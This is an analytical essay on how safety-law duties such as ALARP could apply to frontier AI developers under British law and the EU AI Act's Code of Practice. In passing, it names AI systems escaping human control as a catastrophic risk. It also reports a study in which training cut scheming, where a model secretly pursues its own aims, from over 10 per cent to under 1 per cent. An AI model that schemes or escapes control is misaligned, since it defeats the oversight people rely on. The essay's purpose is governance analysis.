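# Open-Ended Duties to Reduce Risk from Frontier AI, and Whether They Are Carried Out

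## What is an open-ended duty to reduce risk, and how does it differ from a limit?

Safety law controls dangerous activities mainly through limits and open-ended duties. A limit is a fixed level of risk or exposure that nobody may exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. An open-ended duty requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost too much for the safety it adds. Many hazardous industries work under both. For example, British regulations cap the radiation dose that a nuclear worker may receive in a year, and also require the employer to keep doses as far below that cap as is reasonable.

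Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, built by a small number of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The catastrophic risks are harms on the scale of mass deaths or worse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or AI systems escaping human control. Developers have published thresholds of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards, and such a threshold works rather like a limit. It does not settle what else a developer owes the public once it has complied. Older industries have argued over that question for most of a century.

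Suppose the street past a school has a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. A driver doing 29 obeys it, even in fog with children on the pavement. Suppose drivers also have a duty to drive as slowly as is reasonable. Slowing to 20 adds about half a minute over half a mile, which is clearly worth it when school is letting out but may not be at five in the morning on an empty road. A camera can check whether a driver kept to the limit, because it is the same for everyone in all conditions. Checking whether a driver met the duty means going over the driver's reasoning, since what is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

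Limits suit hazards that do no harm below some level. Requiring further reductions makes sense only if some risk remains below the limit. Radiation regulators have long assumed that it does. Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, so a worker at half the limit still runs half the added risk of a worker at the limit. The United States has therefore paired dose limits with a separate principle for about 50 years, requiring facilities to keep exposure as far below the limits as practical, as McDermott (2026) explained in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

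The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may soon end that pairing. On July 1, 2026, it proposed dropping the open-ended principle and keeping the dose limits as they are (NRC, 2026). According to McDermott, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change only removes ambiguity. In the proposed rule, the NRC argued that the linear model may lead to overcautious measures at low doses, and that a "graded approach" would be less subjective. Both complaints apply to open-ended duties well beyond radiation. Such duties cost money where the benefit is uncertain, and the people under them can't easily tell when they have done enough.

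### The rock fall at Marine Colliery

The British form of the duty owes its meaning to a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman who propped up tunnels at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, unsupported at that point. Hidden inside it was a fossilised tree, which formed what miners call a glassy slant, a smooth, slippery body that does not bind to the rock around it.

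Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner's only defence was to prove that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. So the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant and whether the Board had met that standard.

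The Board argued that the wall had looked strong and that nothing had pointed to the flaw. It added that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much. The court disagreed because the Board only had to support the roadways that needed it, and it had never tried to work out which ones did. Timber already held up half of this section, and making the rest safe would not have cost much compared with the value of a life.

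British courts and regulators still use the test that Lord Justice Asquith set out in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The test therefore favours safety, but how strongly it should do so is disputed. A government taskforce proposed in November 2025 to ask only what is "proportionate", according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*.

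Asquith's judgment also requires the owner to do this computation before the accident, and it puts the burden of proof in court on the owner. A company that never considered a precaution would therefore find it hard to show afterwards that it was not worth taking.

### How the wording treats cost

Parliament adopted the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and anyone else the work puts at risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". People often use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, treats the two as the same test. Under ALARP, an employer can refuse a safety measure only when its cost far outweighs the risk it removes. In its guidance to inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), ONR holds every operator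 to the same standard, whatever its size or resources.

ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the form this duty takes in radiation protection. The American regulatory definition, which Epstein quotes in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, requires "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures as far below the dose limits as is practical, taking into account factors such as the state of technology and the economics of improvements in relation to their benefits. Cost is one of several considerations, but the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give it and has no equivalent of gross disproportion. Epstein, who campaigns against the rule, complains that in practice it has come to mean any reduction that is technically feasible, with little regard for cost. If he is right, regulators have applied the rule more strictly than its wording suggests, though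 wording this loose can just as easily be applied too leniently.

"As far as possible" appears stricter because it does not let manufacturers weigh safety against cost. European product law uses the phrase, most prominently for medical devices. A manufacturer still need not add a second alarm that provides no extra protection, and if two protections cannot fit in the same device, it may choose the more effective one. Taken literally, the phrase would require withdrawing the product, since only an unused device poses no risk. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices avoids that result by defining the phrase so that a reduction in risk must not worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. The manufacturer therefore weighs safety against benefit to patients.

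A European directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, with no mention of what is practicable. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's highest court, arguing that it had weakened this duty by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". The court dismissed the case in June 2007, and Britain kept the wording.

### The three-zone model

A regulator enforcing a duty with no fixed end cannot in practice pursue every risk, however small. Britain's solution came from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public is tolerable. The HSE published the guidelines (HSE, 1988), revised them in 1992, and expanded its model of tolerable risk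 in 2001.

The model sorts risks into three zones by a person's yearly chance of being killed. The figures below come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft the regulator published for consultation in July.

| Zone | Member of the public | Worker | What the nuclear regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | expects urgent action and may consider closing the facility |
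| Tolerable only if ALARP | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | looks for further reductions, with effort that depends on the risk |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 | does not usually seek improvements |

If 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a risk at the upper boundary, the plant will kill about one of them a year on average, compared with about one a century at the lower boundary. Risks in the top zone are too high even for people in the most dangerous trades, such as offshore fishing, while those at the bottom are similar to the risk of crossing the road. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, which are more like the accidents people worry AI could cause, ONR has a separate pair of figures for a whole site, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

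In law, the duty applies in every zone of the model, not just the middle one. The boundaries between zones have no legal force; inspectors use them to decide where to spend their time. ONR points out that an operator may therefore run an unacceptable risk even after doing everything reasonably practicable, or be in breach over a trivial risk because it has neglected some cheap precaution. The upper boundary is also not a limit in the strict sense, unlike the dose limits that Parliament has approved in regulations. ONR says an old plant above it may continue for a while if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down.

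In practice, though, the middle zone is where the duty makes a difference. Above it, the regulator steps in because the risk is so large, and below it, the regulator has stopped looking. In between, the operator already meets the limit, so the duty is the only reason anyone has to demand more. Take a plant whose nearest neighbour faces a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, a fifth of the upper boundary. If a new filter would halve that risk at modest cost, the operator must still fit it.

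Regulators decide where the middle zone ends, and ONR proposes to move that line for routine radiation doses. Its current principles call the lower boundary a "basic safety objective", a target for operators. The draft renames it the "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) explains in the consultation paper that inspectors should seek no further improvement once a plant meets this level. The line would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year for people living off the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for staff who do not work with radiation. The regulator considers the risk at those doses too low to deserve its attention, even where some further reduction is technically possible. The statutory duty would not change, but a plant that gives its neighbours 0.05 millisieverts a year would move out of the zone where inspectors may press for further reductions.

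The UK government told Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review the tolerability framework, and ONR intends to revise its risk figures again once the panel reports. The Health and Safety Executive is also rewriting its guidelines for inspectors, but it does not intend to change the principles behind the three zones (HSE, 2025).

### Four signs of a binding duty

An operator can announce that its risks are ALARP without having changed a single decision to make them so. That is token compliance, and from outside it can look much like the real thing. Four signs help to tell them apart, whether the operator runs a reactor or trains AI models:

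1. The operator adopts safety measures that no limit required.
2. It keeps an options record, a written list of the measures it considered, those it adopted, and its reasons for refusing the rest.
3. The risk keeps falling while the limit stays put.
4. A regulator or court acts against someone who was within the limit.

Extra measures are the most direct evidence, but their motive is hard to establish. A company may add a safeguard because its customers want one or because it expects a stricter limit next year, and would have done so without the duty. Some additions also do little good. ONR warns that a safety device can create a new hazard by going off when it should not. The absence of extra measures can also mislead, because in a mature industry, relevant good practice (the precautions that a regulator already accepts as the normal minimum for a hazard) may cover nearly everything worth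 doing. An operator who follows it and adds nothing has then complied in full. This is less likely for a new technology, which has little settled practice to follow, and ONR accepts good practice only as a starting point for novel hazards.

The options record exists because ONR wants every operator to explain what more it could do to reduce risk and why it should not do it. ONR expects the record to begin with the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations of measures. The law does not require a specific document, but a nuclear operator must put the evidence in its safety case, the structured written argument that its plant is safe. A good record lets an outsider see where the operator stopped and challenge its reasons.

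It is also the easiest of the four signs to fake. The operator can write it after taking the decision, leave out the option it least wants to discuss, or inflate the costs. ONR's example of inflation is charging a safety measure with the full cost of a shutdown that would have happened anyway. Even honest records can stop serving their purpose. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of the government's taskforce, urged that safety cases go back to being documents for operators to use, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". One check, based on Asquith's point about timing, is whether the record predates the decision. A record that does, and that contains at least one option the operator first resisted and then adopted, is much stronger evidence than a long one compiled for an inspector.

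Falling risk is persuasive evidence that operators are carrying out a duty to reduce it, because an unchanged limit cannot explain the fall, at least where operators were already comfortably within that limit. But risk also falls when equipment improves or old plants close, and firms sometimes cut an activity because it is no longer profitable. The estimate of risk may also fall because the calculation changed, even if the plant did not. Steady risk might only mean that the operator has reached the point where further reduction is not worth the cost, and risk may properly rise for a time while a team dismantles an old reactor to remove a larger danger.

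For rare catastrophes, nobody can observe the trend at all. Suppose one site has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 100 people, and another has a chance of 1 in 10,000,000. Over 40 years, the first has a 99.96 per cent chance of having no such accident, and the second a 99.9996 per cent chance. Their accident records will almost certainly be the same, even though one site is a hundred times safer, so a claim that such a risk has fallen rests on a model of it. The third sign is therefore much stronger for radiation doses, which a worker's badge records every day, than for reactor accidents or catastrophes that AI might cause.

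Enforcement against an operator within the limit is the strongest evidence that the duty binds, because the limit gave no ground for it. A lack of enforcement is weaker evidence that the duty doesn't bind, because inspectors may have found nothing wrong, settled the matter in a meeting that left no public record, or chosen not to look. British nuclear inspectors choose not to look at the lowest levels of risk, even though the duty still applies there. Some enforcement is also weak evidence. Punishing a firm for ignoring a published code of practice is close to enforcing a limit, and a penalty for missing paperwork shows only that the paperwork was compulsory. Many cases, like that of Edwards, begin after someone has died, when the missing precaution looks cheap and obvious. An order to do more is much stronger evidence if it comes before any accident and the operator had met every numerical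 limit.

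## How is the stopping point worked out, and can that be done for a frontier model?

An operator who stops reducing a risk must be able to explain why the next safety measure was not worth taking. British regulators have a procedure for working this out, which ends by comparing the measure's costs and benefits. It suits pipelines and chemical plants, where engineers can estimate how often things leak or explode. The arithmetic is no harder for a frontier model, but the chance of a catastrophe is so uncertain an input that most safeguards could turn out to be worth taking or not.

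### The procedure in order

The operator starts with relevant good practice. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, this settles the great majority of cases without requiring a calculation. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an operator may not argue against good practice on cost grounds unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.

For hazards that are large, complex or new, the operator then lists what else it could do. ONR prefers measures that remove a hazard, such as switching to a hydraulic fluid that can't catch fire, and prefers engineered protection to instructions for staff. UKOPA, the trade association for Britain's onshore pipeline companies, advises its members in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) to adopt every measure on the list unless they can document why it is not reasonably practicable.

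For each measure, the operator then estimates how much harm it would prevent and what it would cost. Pipeline engineers list the ways a stretch of pipe could fail, multiply the yearly frequency of each failure by the number of casualties it would cause, and add up the results to get the expected number of casualties a year. They repeat the calculation with the measure in place, and the difference is the number of casualties the measure is expected to prevent each year.

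HSE lets the firm count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and any lasting loss of production. The firm must subtract whatever the measure saves it, such as by avoiding damage to its own plant, and it can't count the cost of a deluxe version when a plain one would do. The benefits must include avoided deaths, injuries, illness and evacuations, along with any other kind of accident the measure also prevents.

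The last step is the comparison. An operator may refuse a measure only if

C > k × B

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, B is the yearly value of the harm it prevents, and k is the disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. With k at 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With k at 10, a firm must be willing to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm.

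No court has said what k should be, and HSE has no formula for it. Its inspectors start from figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. UKOPA recommends 10 to members that have not chosen their own figure.

The operator also needs a value for each death avoided. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which the regulator updated in November 2026, puts it at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output and health care. UKOPA adjusts HSE's 2001 figure of £1m for inflation to get about £2.5m, which it treats as a minimum.

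HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the values HSE used in 2003, eliminating this risk would prevent harm worth £9,283. Multiplying that by 10 gives about £93,000, which the company might reasonably have to spend over the life of the plant. The sum is small for an accident that would kill 20 people because there is only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that it will ever happen.

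### The same sum for a frontier model

Suppose a frontier model has a yearly probability p of leading to an event that kills 10,000 people, such as a biological attack that the attackers could not have managed without it. A safeguard would cost £20m a year and cut p by 30 per cent. Take £2m as the value of a death avoided, a round figure close to HSE's, and set k at 10. The most the developer must spend on this safeguard each year is then

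10 × p × 0.3 × 10,000 × £2m = p × £60 billion

| Yearly probability of the event | Value of the harm prevented | Most the developer must spend | The £20m safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £6,000 | £60,000 | may refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | £600,000 | £6m | may refuse |
| 1 in 100 | £60m | £600m | must adopt |

The verdict changes at a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Using HSE's exact value for a death moves that point to about 1 in 3,400, and lowering k from 10 to 3 moves it to 1 in 900. These shifts are small compared with the ten-thousandfold range of probabilities in the table, and no record of past catastrophes can rule out either end of that range. If p could lie anywhere in that range, the test gives a firm answer only for safeguards that cost less than £60,000 or more than £600m a year.

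British regulators already have a rule for uncertain inputs, and it favours safety. HSE warns that some inputs may be out by a factor of three or more. Unless a firm has already used the most cautious value, its refusal to adopt a safeguard is unconvincing if the cost exceeds the threshold by less than that factor. Suppose a developer's best estimate of the risk is 1 in 10,000, but the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower. With a threshold of £6m, the developer could confidently refuse only a safeguard that cost more than £600m, so a rule meant for threefold errors would oblige it to adopt almost any safeguard.

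### A narrow model, where the numbers exist

For some AI models, engineers can get the numbers they need. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at HSE, studied a neural network that inspects X-ray images of welds. They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong outputs, and calculate it by multiplying the probability of each output, for each true condition of the weld, by the cost of acting on that output.

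They tested the network on 246 images. It passed 7 of 45 porous welds and 2 of 64 cracked ones as sound. They then compared three ways of working: a human inspector checks every image, the network decides alone, or the network refers a weld to the inspector when it detects one of the two more serious defects. They assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, to make the comparison as hard as possible for the network.

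For a sound weld, the human check costs £350, the network alone £93 and the mixed approach £44. For a cracked weld, the human check costs £1,350 and each of the others more than £3,000, because a missed crack can burst a pressure vessel. The cheapest approach overall therefore depends on how many welds are sound. If the defects are evenly split among the three types, the mixed approach is cheapest once more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

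The stopping rule compares the cost of testing the network further with the value of doing so. More testing has value only if it might change the choice between the three approaches. Di Francesco and colleagues value 100 images of welds with one particular defect at no more than £5,107. If testing would cost more than that, they consider the model risk to be ALARP. This is more lenient than the British legal test because it lets the firm stop as soon as cost exceeds benefit, which amounts to setting k at 1.

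The method works in this example because a weld can be in only four conditions, the researchers had labelled images of each, and they could roughly estimate the cost of a burst vessel. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, or a set of labelled examples for testing.

### Where the probability would come from

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, give the fullest account of this difficulty in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgment. The worst outcomes are rare and may happen in ways nobody has thought of. The information is also split between developers, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

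A developer that will have to spend money if the estimate is high also has a reason to produce a low one. To make a low estimate harder to engineer, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among separate assessors, so that no single assessor controls the answer. For a biological attack, one would judge how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and others would cover production, preparation and release. But errors multiply when the five estimates are combined, so if each is three times too low, the combined figure is 243 times too low.

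Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should give a number anyway, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. They reviewed the frameworks of five developers, the latest from March 2025, and found that none made any provision for putting probabilities on risk. They believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, so they expect honest figures to embarrass the companies. But their case for publishing does not depend on that belief, because outsiders can challenge a figure of 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a statement that the risk is acceptable.

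An honest guess would usually be a range, and the result can depend on how the developer uses it. Suppose it considers the three probabilities in the table equally likely. If it takes the middle one, the ceiling is £6m and it may refuse the £20m safeguard. But the average is about 1 in 300, because the highest figure is so much larger than the other two, and this raises the ceiling to £202m. The average is the right figure for calculating an expected benefit. If the developer thinks there is even 1 chance in 30 that the highest figure is correct, it must adopt the safeguard. However, this approach lets anyone who insists on a still higher figure raise the ceiling almost as far as they like.

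The same range can be used to estimate the value of better evidence. With k at 1, the safeguard costs £20m and prevents an average of £20.2m of harm, so it barely pays for itself. A developer that knew the true probability would buy the safeguard only in the worst case and save the £20m in the other two. By the method Di Francesco and colleagues used for welds, that knowledge would be worth about £13m a year. Research that only narrowed the range would be worth less, but still enough to pay for a lot of testing.

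Some safeguards can be compared without knowing how likely the harm is. If one safeguard cuts a risk by 30 per cent for £20m and another cuts the same risk by 20 per cent for £5m, the second is better value whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Tests can give some idea of these relative effects. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, on training models to reason about safety rules before they act. The training reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A safeguard may work less well against a real attacker than in a test. Ranking safeguards this way can help a developer decide which to buy first, but not when to stop adding more.

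### When the harm is extinction

If the event could kill everyone, then at £2m per life, the loss of 8 billion people would be valued at £16,000 trillion. The £20m safeguard would then be compulsory even if the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 2 billion, which no method could distinguish from zero. The test would require nearly every safeguard whatever its cost, so the duty would be close to one of reducing risk "as far as possible".

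Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, encountered this problem while examining how developers use safety cases. They write that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may go ahead once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

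But ALARP can't set a stopping point on its own, because somebody first has to put a finite value on the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost can be disproportionate to that.

Their practical advice is more convincing. They criticise developers for building safety cases around the finished model, whereas an aerospace engineer would justify each decision from the design stage onwards. A developer following that example would start with the dangerous material in its training data, which it cannot remove completely. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add protection where that training falls short, and record who accepted the residual risk. This gives outsiders decisions to question, but it doesn't settle how much protection is enough.

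In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts finite values on extinction. He starts from the $10m that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones leaves out future generations, so the result doesn't depend on any view about people who have not been born.

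In the model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of a single extinction event that may strike at the end of a decade. Each extra dollar of safety spending achieves a little less than the one before, and society stops when the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The main case rests on these assumptions:

- The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything.
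- Half of that risk is impossible to remove at any price.
- Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the rest.

The best course is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 per cent of output, or nearly $7,000 a year for each American. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the rest it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Cutting the starting risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with everything else unchanged, lowers the best level of spending from 15.8 per cent of output to zero.

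So even when the harm is extinction, the benefit of a safeguard does not always exceed its cost. The £20m safeguard looked compulsory at absurdly low probabilities because it was assumed to remove 30 per cent of the risk. In Jones's main case, spending a whole year of American output removes only 25 per cent. For extinction, the assumed effect of the safeguard may be harder to defend than the size of the risk, and nobody has measured that effect. Jones's estimate is also for a whole society, and it compares benefit with cost without any disproportion factor. It suggests that the world should probably be spending far more than it does, but it can't be used to decide whether a particular developer should buy a particular safeguard.

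### Delay and lost usefulness

For many AI safeguards, the main drawback would be a later release or a less useful model. British guidance covers a similar delay, when an oil platform shuts down so that engineers can fit a safety device. The oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later, so HSE lets the company count as a cost the interest it loses by waiting and some extra running costs, but not the full value of the oil.

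Suppose a model would earn £1 billion in profit over a year, and a safeguard delays its release by four weeks. If those four weeks of profit are lost for good, the delay costs £77m. If the company earns the same money four weeks later, the delay costs about £2.7m at HSE's discount rate of 3.5 per cent. The developer will say that the profit is lost, since a newer model will overtake this one on roughly the same date even if this one is released late. That is a fair point under HSE's rule, which treats production as deferred only when the life of a plant depends on how long it operates rather than on the calendar date. But the developer would have to show that customers had gone elsewhere, rather than waiting or continuing to pay for its previous model.

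Lost usefulness is harder to deal with. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes turn away a vaccine researcher. Under HSE's rules, only costs to the company count, so the researcher's lost time matters only if it leads to a cancelled subscription. This understates the burden that safeguards place on society. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a scientific advance may be worth a great deal to the public but add little to the developer's revenue.

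Developers might reply that people would also die if a model that could help cure diseases were slowed down. The British test largely excludes that argument. ONR takes the view that it has no authority to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on" when it decides what a nuclear operator must do. Parliament could give an AI regulator wider instructions, but it would then have to decide whether the lives a model might save in ten years should excuse a risk the model creates now.

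### Stopping without a reliable probability

Neither HSE nor ONR accepts the calculation as the sole argument for refusing a measure, and ONR regards the whole test as mainly a matter of reasoned judgment. UKOPA says that when nobody can estimate the benefit with enough certainty, the operator must fall back on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is not a good enough reason for failing to act. Such cases are rare for pipelines but could include nearly every safeguard for a frontier model, so the developer would still need some other reason to stop adding them.

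Good practice could supply a stopping point. If most developers already run a certain filter, a regulator can expect the rest to run it too, and nobody has to estimate p. But frontier AI lacks the well-established standards that other dangerous industries rely on, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Without them, a regulator would compare developers with each other, and an industry in which everyone does too little would pass. Copying the most careful company doesn't solve this either, at least under British law, because ONR asks for good practice rather than best practice.

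Koessler and colleagues describe another approach, already used in many industries, which sets a hard limit on risk and applies ALARP below it. The limit rules out the worst risks, whatever it would cost to reduce them. It also stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen its own results. But somebody has to choose the limit, and existing ones differ enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British guidelines on transporting dangerous substances set the limit at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, while the Swiss environment office sets it at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

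Even under the looser British limit, the developer could not run the model in the worked example, because a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people is far over the limit. A model just under the limit, at 1 in 10,000, could stay in use, and the cost test would require the developer to spend at most £6m on the safeguard that removes 30 per cent of the risk. That safeguard costs £20m, so it would become compulsory only if the risk reached 1 in 3,000, which is over the limit. On these figures, the open-ended duty would add only fairly cheap measures to what the limit requires. It would add more if a safeguard worked against several kinds of catastrophe, because the developer would have to count all of the harm prevented.

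The limit depends on the same uncertain probability as the cost test, so Koessler and colleagues don't recommend letting risk estimates alone decide whether a model goes ahead. They would have developers set an acceptable level of risk, work out roughly which abilities would push a model past it, and use those abilities as the main trigger for safeguards. Developers can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen far more reliably than they can estimate how many people will die as a result. A risk estimate above the limit could still lead to, for example, a report to the company's board, another round of outside testing or a regulator's veto.

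## Does any law require frontier AI developers to go on reducing risk once it is acceptable?

No statute now in force clearly requires this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate serious risks, but it doesn't specify how far. The code of practice that details this duty lets developers stop reducing risk at a level they define themselves. Laws in California and New York mostly require developers to keep their own published promises. American negligence law contains an open-ended duty, but courts normally apply it only after someone has suffered harm.

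Suppose a developer's model could help people make biological weapons. The developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy for limiting catastrophic risk, treats the model as acceptable if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get such help succeed in testing. In fact, 1 in 300 succeed. An engineer then proposes a second filter that would cut the rate to 1 in 600, with little cost and little effect on ordinary users. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer would have to install the filter unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The laws that cover AI are much less clear about whether it would have to.

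### Article 55 and the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the applications that companies build with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, which are applications for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applicants or grading exams. A frontier developer comes under Article 9 only if it also supplies such a system.

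Article 55, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints, requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which is a vague standard, but it sets no standard for how far developers must reduce systemic risks. It doesn't mention an acceptable level of risk, technical feasibility or cost.

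The Act probably requires developers to do more than take some action on each risk, but less than carry on for as long as any risk is possible, which for a capable model means forever. It requires the measures in its codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks, and a proportionate response to a risk of mass death would probably include a cheap filter that halves it. *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, adds that developers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. To require such a filter, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers, would have to rely on very general wording.

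### How the Code of Practice decides when to stop

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies subject to Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text from July 2025, opens with a statement by the independent experts the Commission appointed to lead the drafting.

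Measure 1.2 sets out the main procedure. Before releasing a model, the developer must:

1. identify the systemic risks that could come from it;
2. analyse each one, using tests of the model and other evidence;
3. determine whether the risks are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

The fourth step applies only if the third finds that the risks are not acceptable. Once a developer's risks are acceptable, nothing in the procedure requires it to look for another worthwhile safeguard. Measure 4.2 has the same structure. It forbids the developer to proceed with a model whose risks are not acceptable, and requires it to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is a serious obligation, since it can keep a product off the market, but it sets a limit on risk and does not require the developer to reduce risk below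 that limit.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, since the Code sets no level that every developer must meet. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, and it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that choice. The Code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that developers use to decide whether their risks are acceptable.

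Developers must justify their criteria, so the AI Office can challenge the justification. A developer would struggle to defend calling a 50 per cent success rate for would-be bioterrorists acceptable. It is much harder to show that the limit should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, because no one knows much about how likely a successful attempt is to lead to an attack.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand people who try to get round them. The glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose. Under the commitment above Measure 5.1, that purpose is to ensure that risks are acceptable. A developer could therefore argue that the second filter is unnecessary, because the risk was already acceptable without it.

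### The safety margin, continuous mitigation and the state of the art

Three parts of the Code could require more than this procedure suggests. One is the safety margin that developers must include when they apply their criteria. It has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for later improvements in the model, and for safeguards that stop working. If the developer in the example thought that real attackers might succeed twice as often as its testers, it would need a measured rate below 1 in 200, and its 1 in 300 would still pass. If it allowed for a fourfold error, it would need a rate below 1 in 400, and the second filter would become compulsory. A large margin can therefore require a lot of extra safety, but once the developer has met the margin, it can stop adding safeguards, however cheap the next one is.

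Measure 1.2 also requires the developer to keep testing and monitoring a model throughout its life, and to "implement systemic risk mitigations" in light of what it finds. Unlike the four-step procedure, this requirement doesn't depend on whether the risk is acceptable, which makes it the best basis in the Code's main text for an open-ended duty. A developer can still read it more narrowly, as a duty to repair its defences when circumstances change. The developer must act if users discover a trick that raises the success rate from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50, but the requirement doesn't specify how much further it should go if the rate stays at 1 in 300.

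The strongest wording is in the first recital, under which appropriate measures will "often require" developers to adopt "at least the state of the art". The only exception is where something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. A safeguard that fails once in 300 attempts does not do that, so this wording favours the second filter if the filter is among the best available. The glossary defines best practice as the methods developers accept as the best at the time, and places the state of the art beyond it. This is more demanding than good practice, the British starting point.

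However, the recital says only "often", and the later measures apply the state-of-the-art standard inconsistently. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the developer's framework, model tests and methods of estimating risk must be at least state of the art. Measure 5.1, which covers the safeguards that reduce risk, requires only that they be appropriate. The Code is therefore stricter about how developers measure risk than about how far they reduce it.

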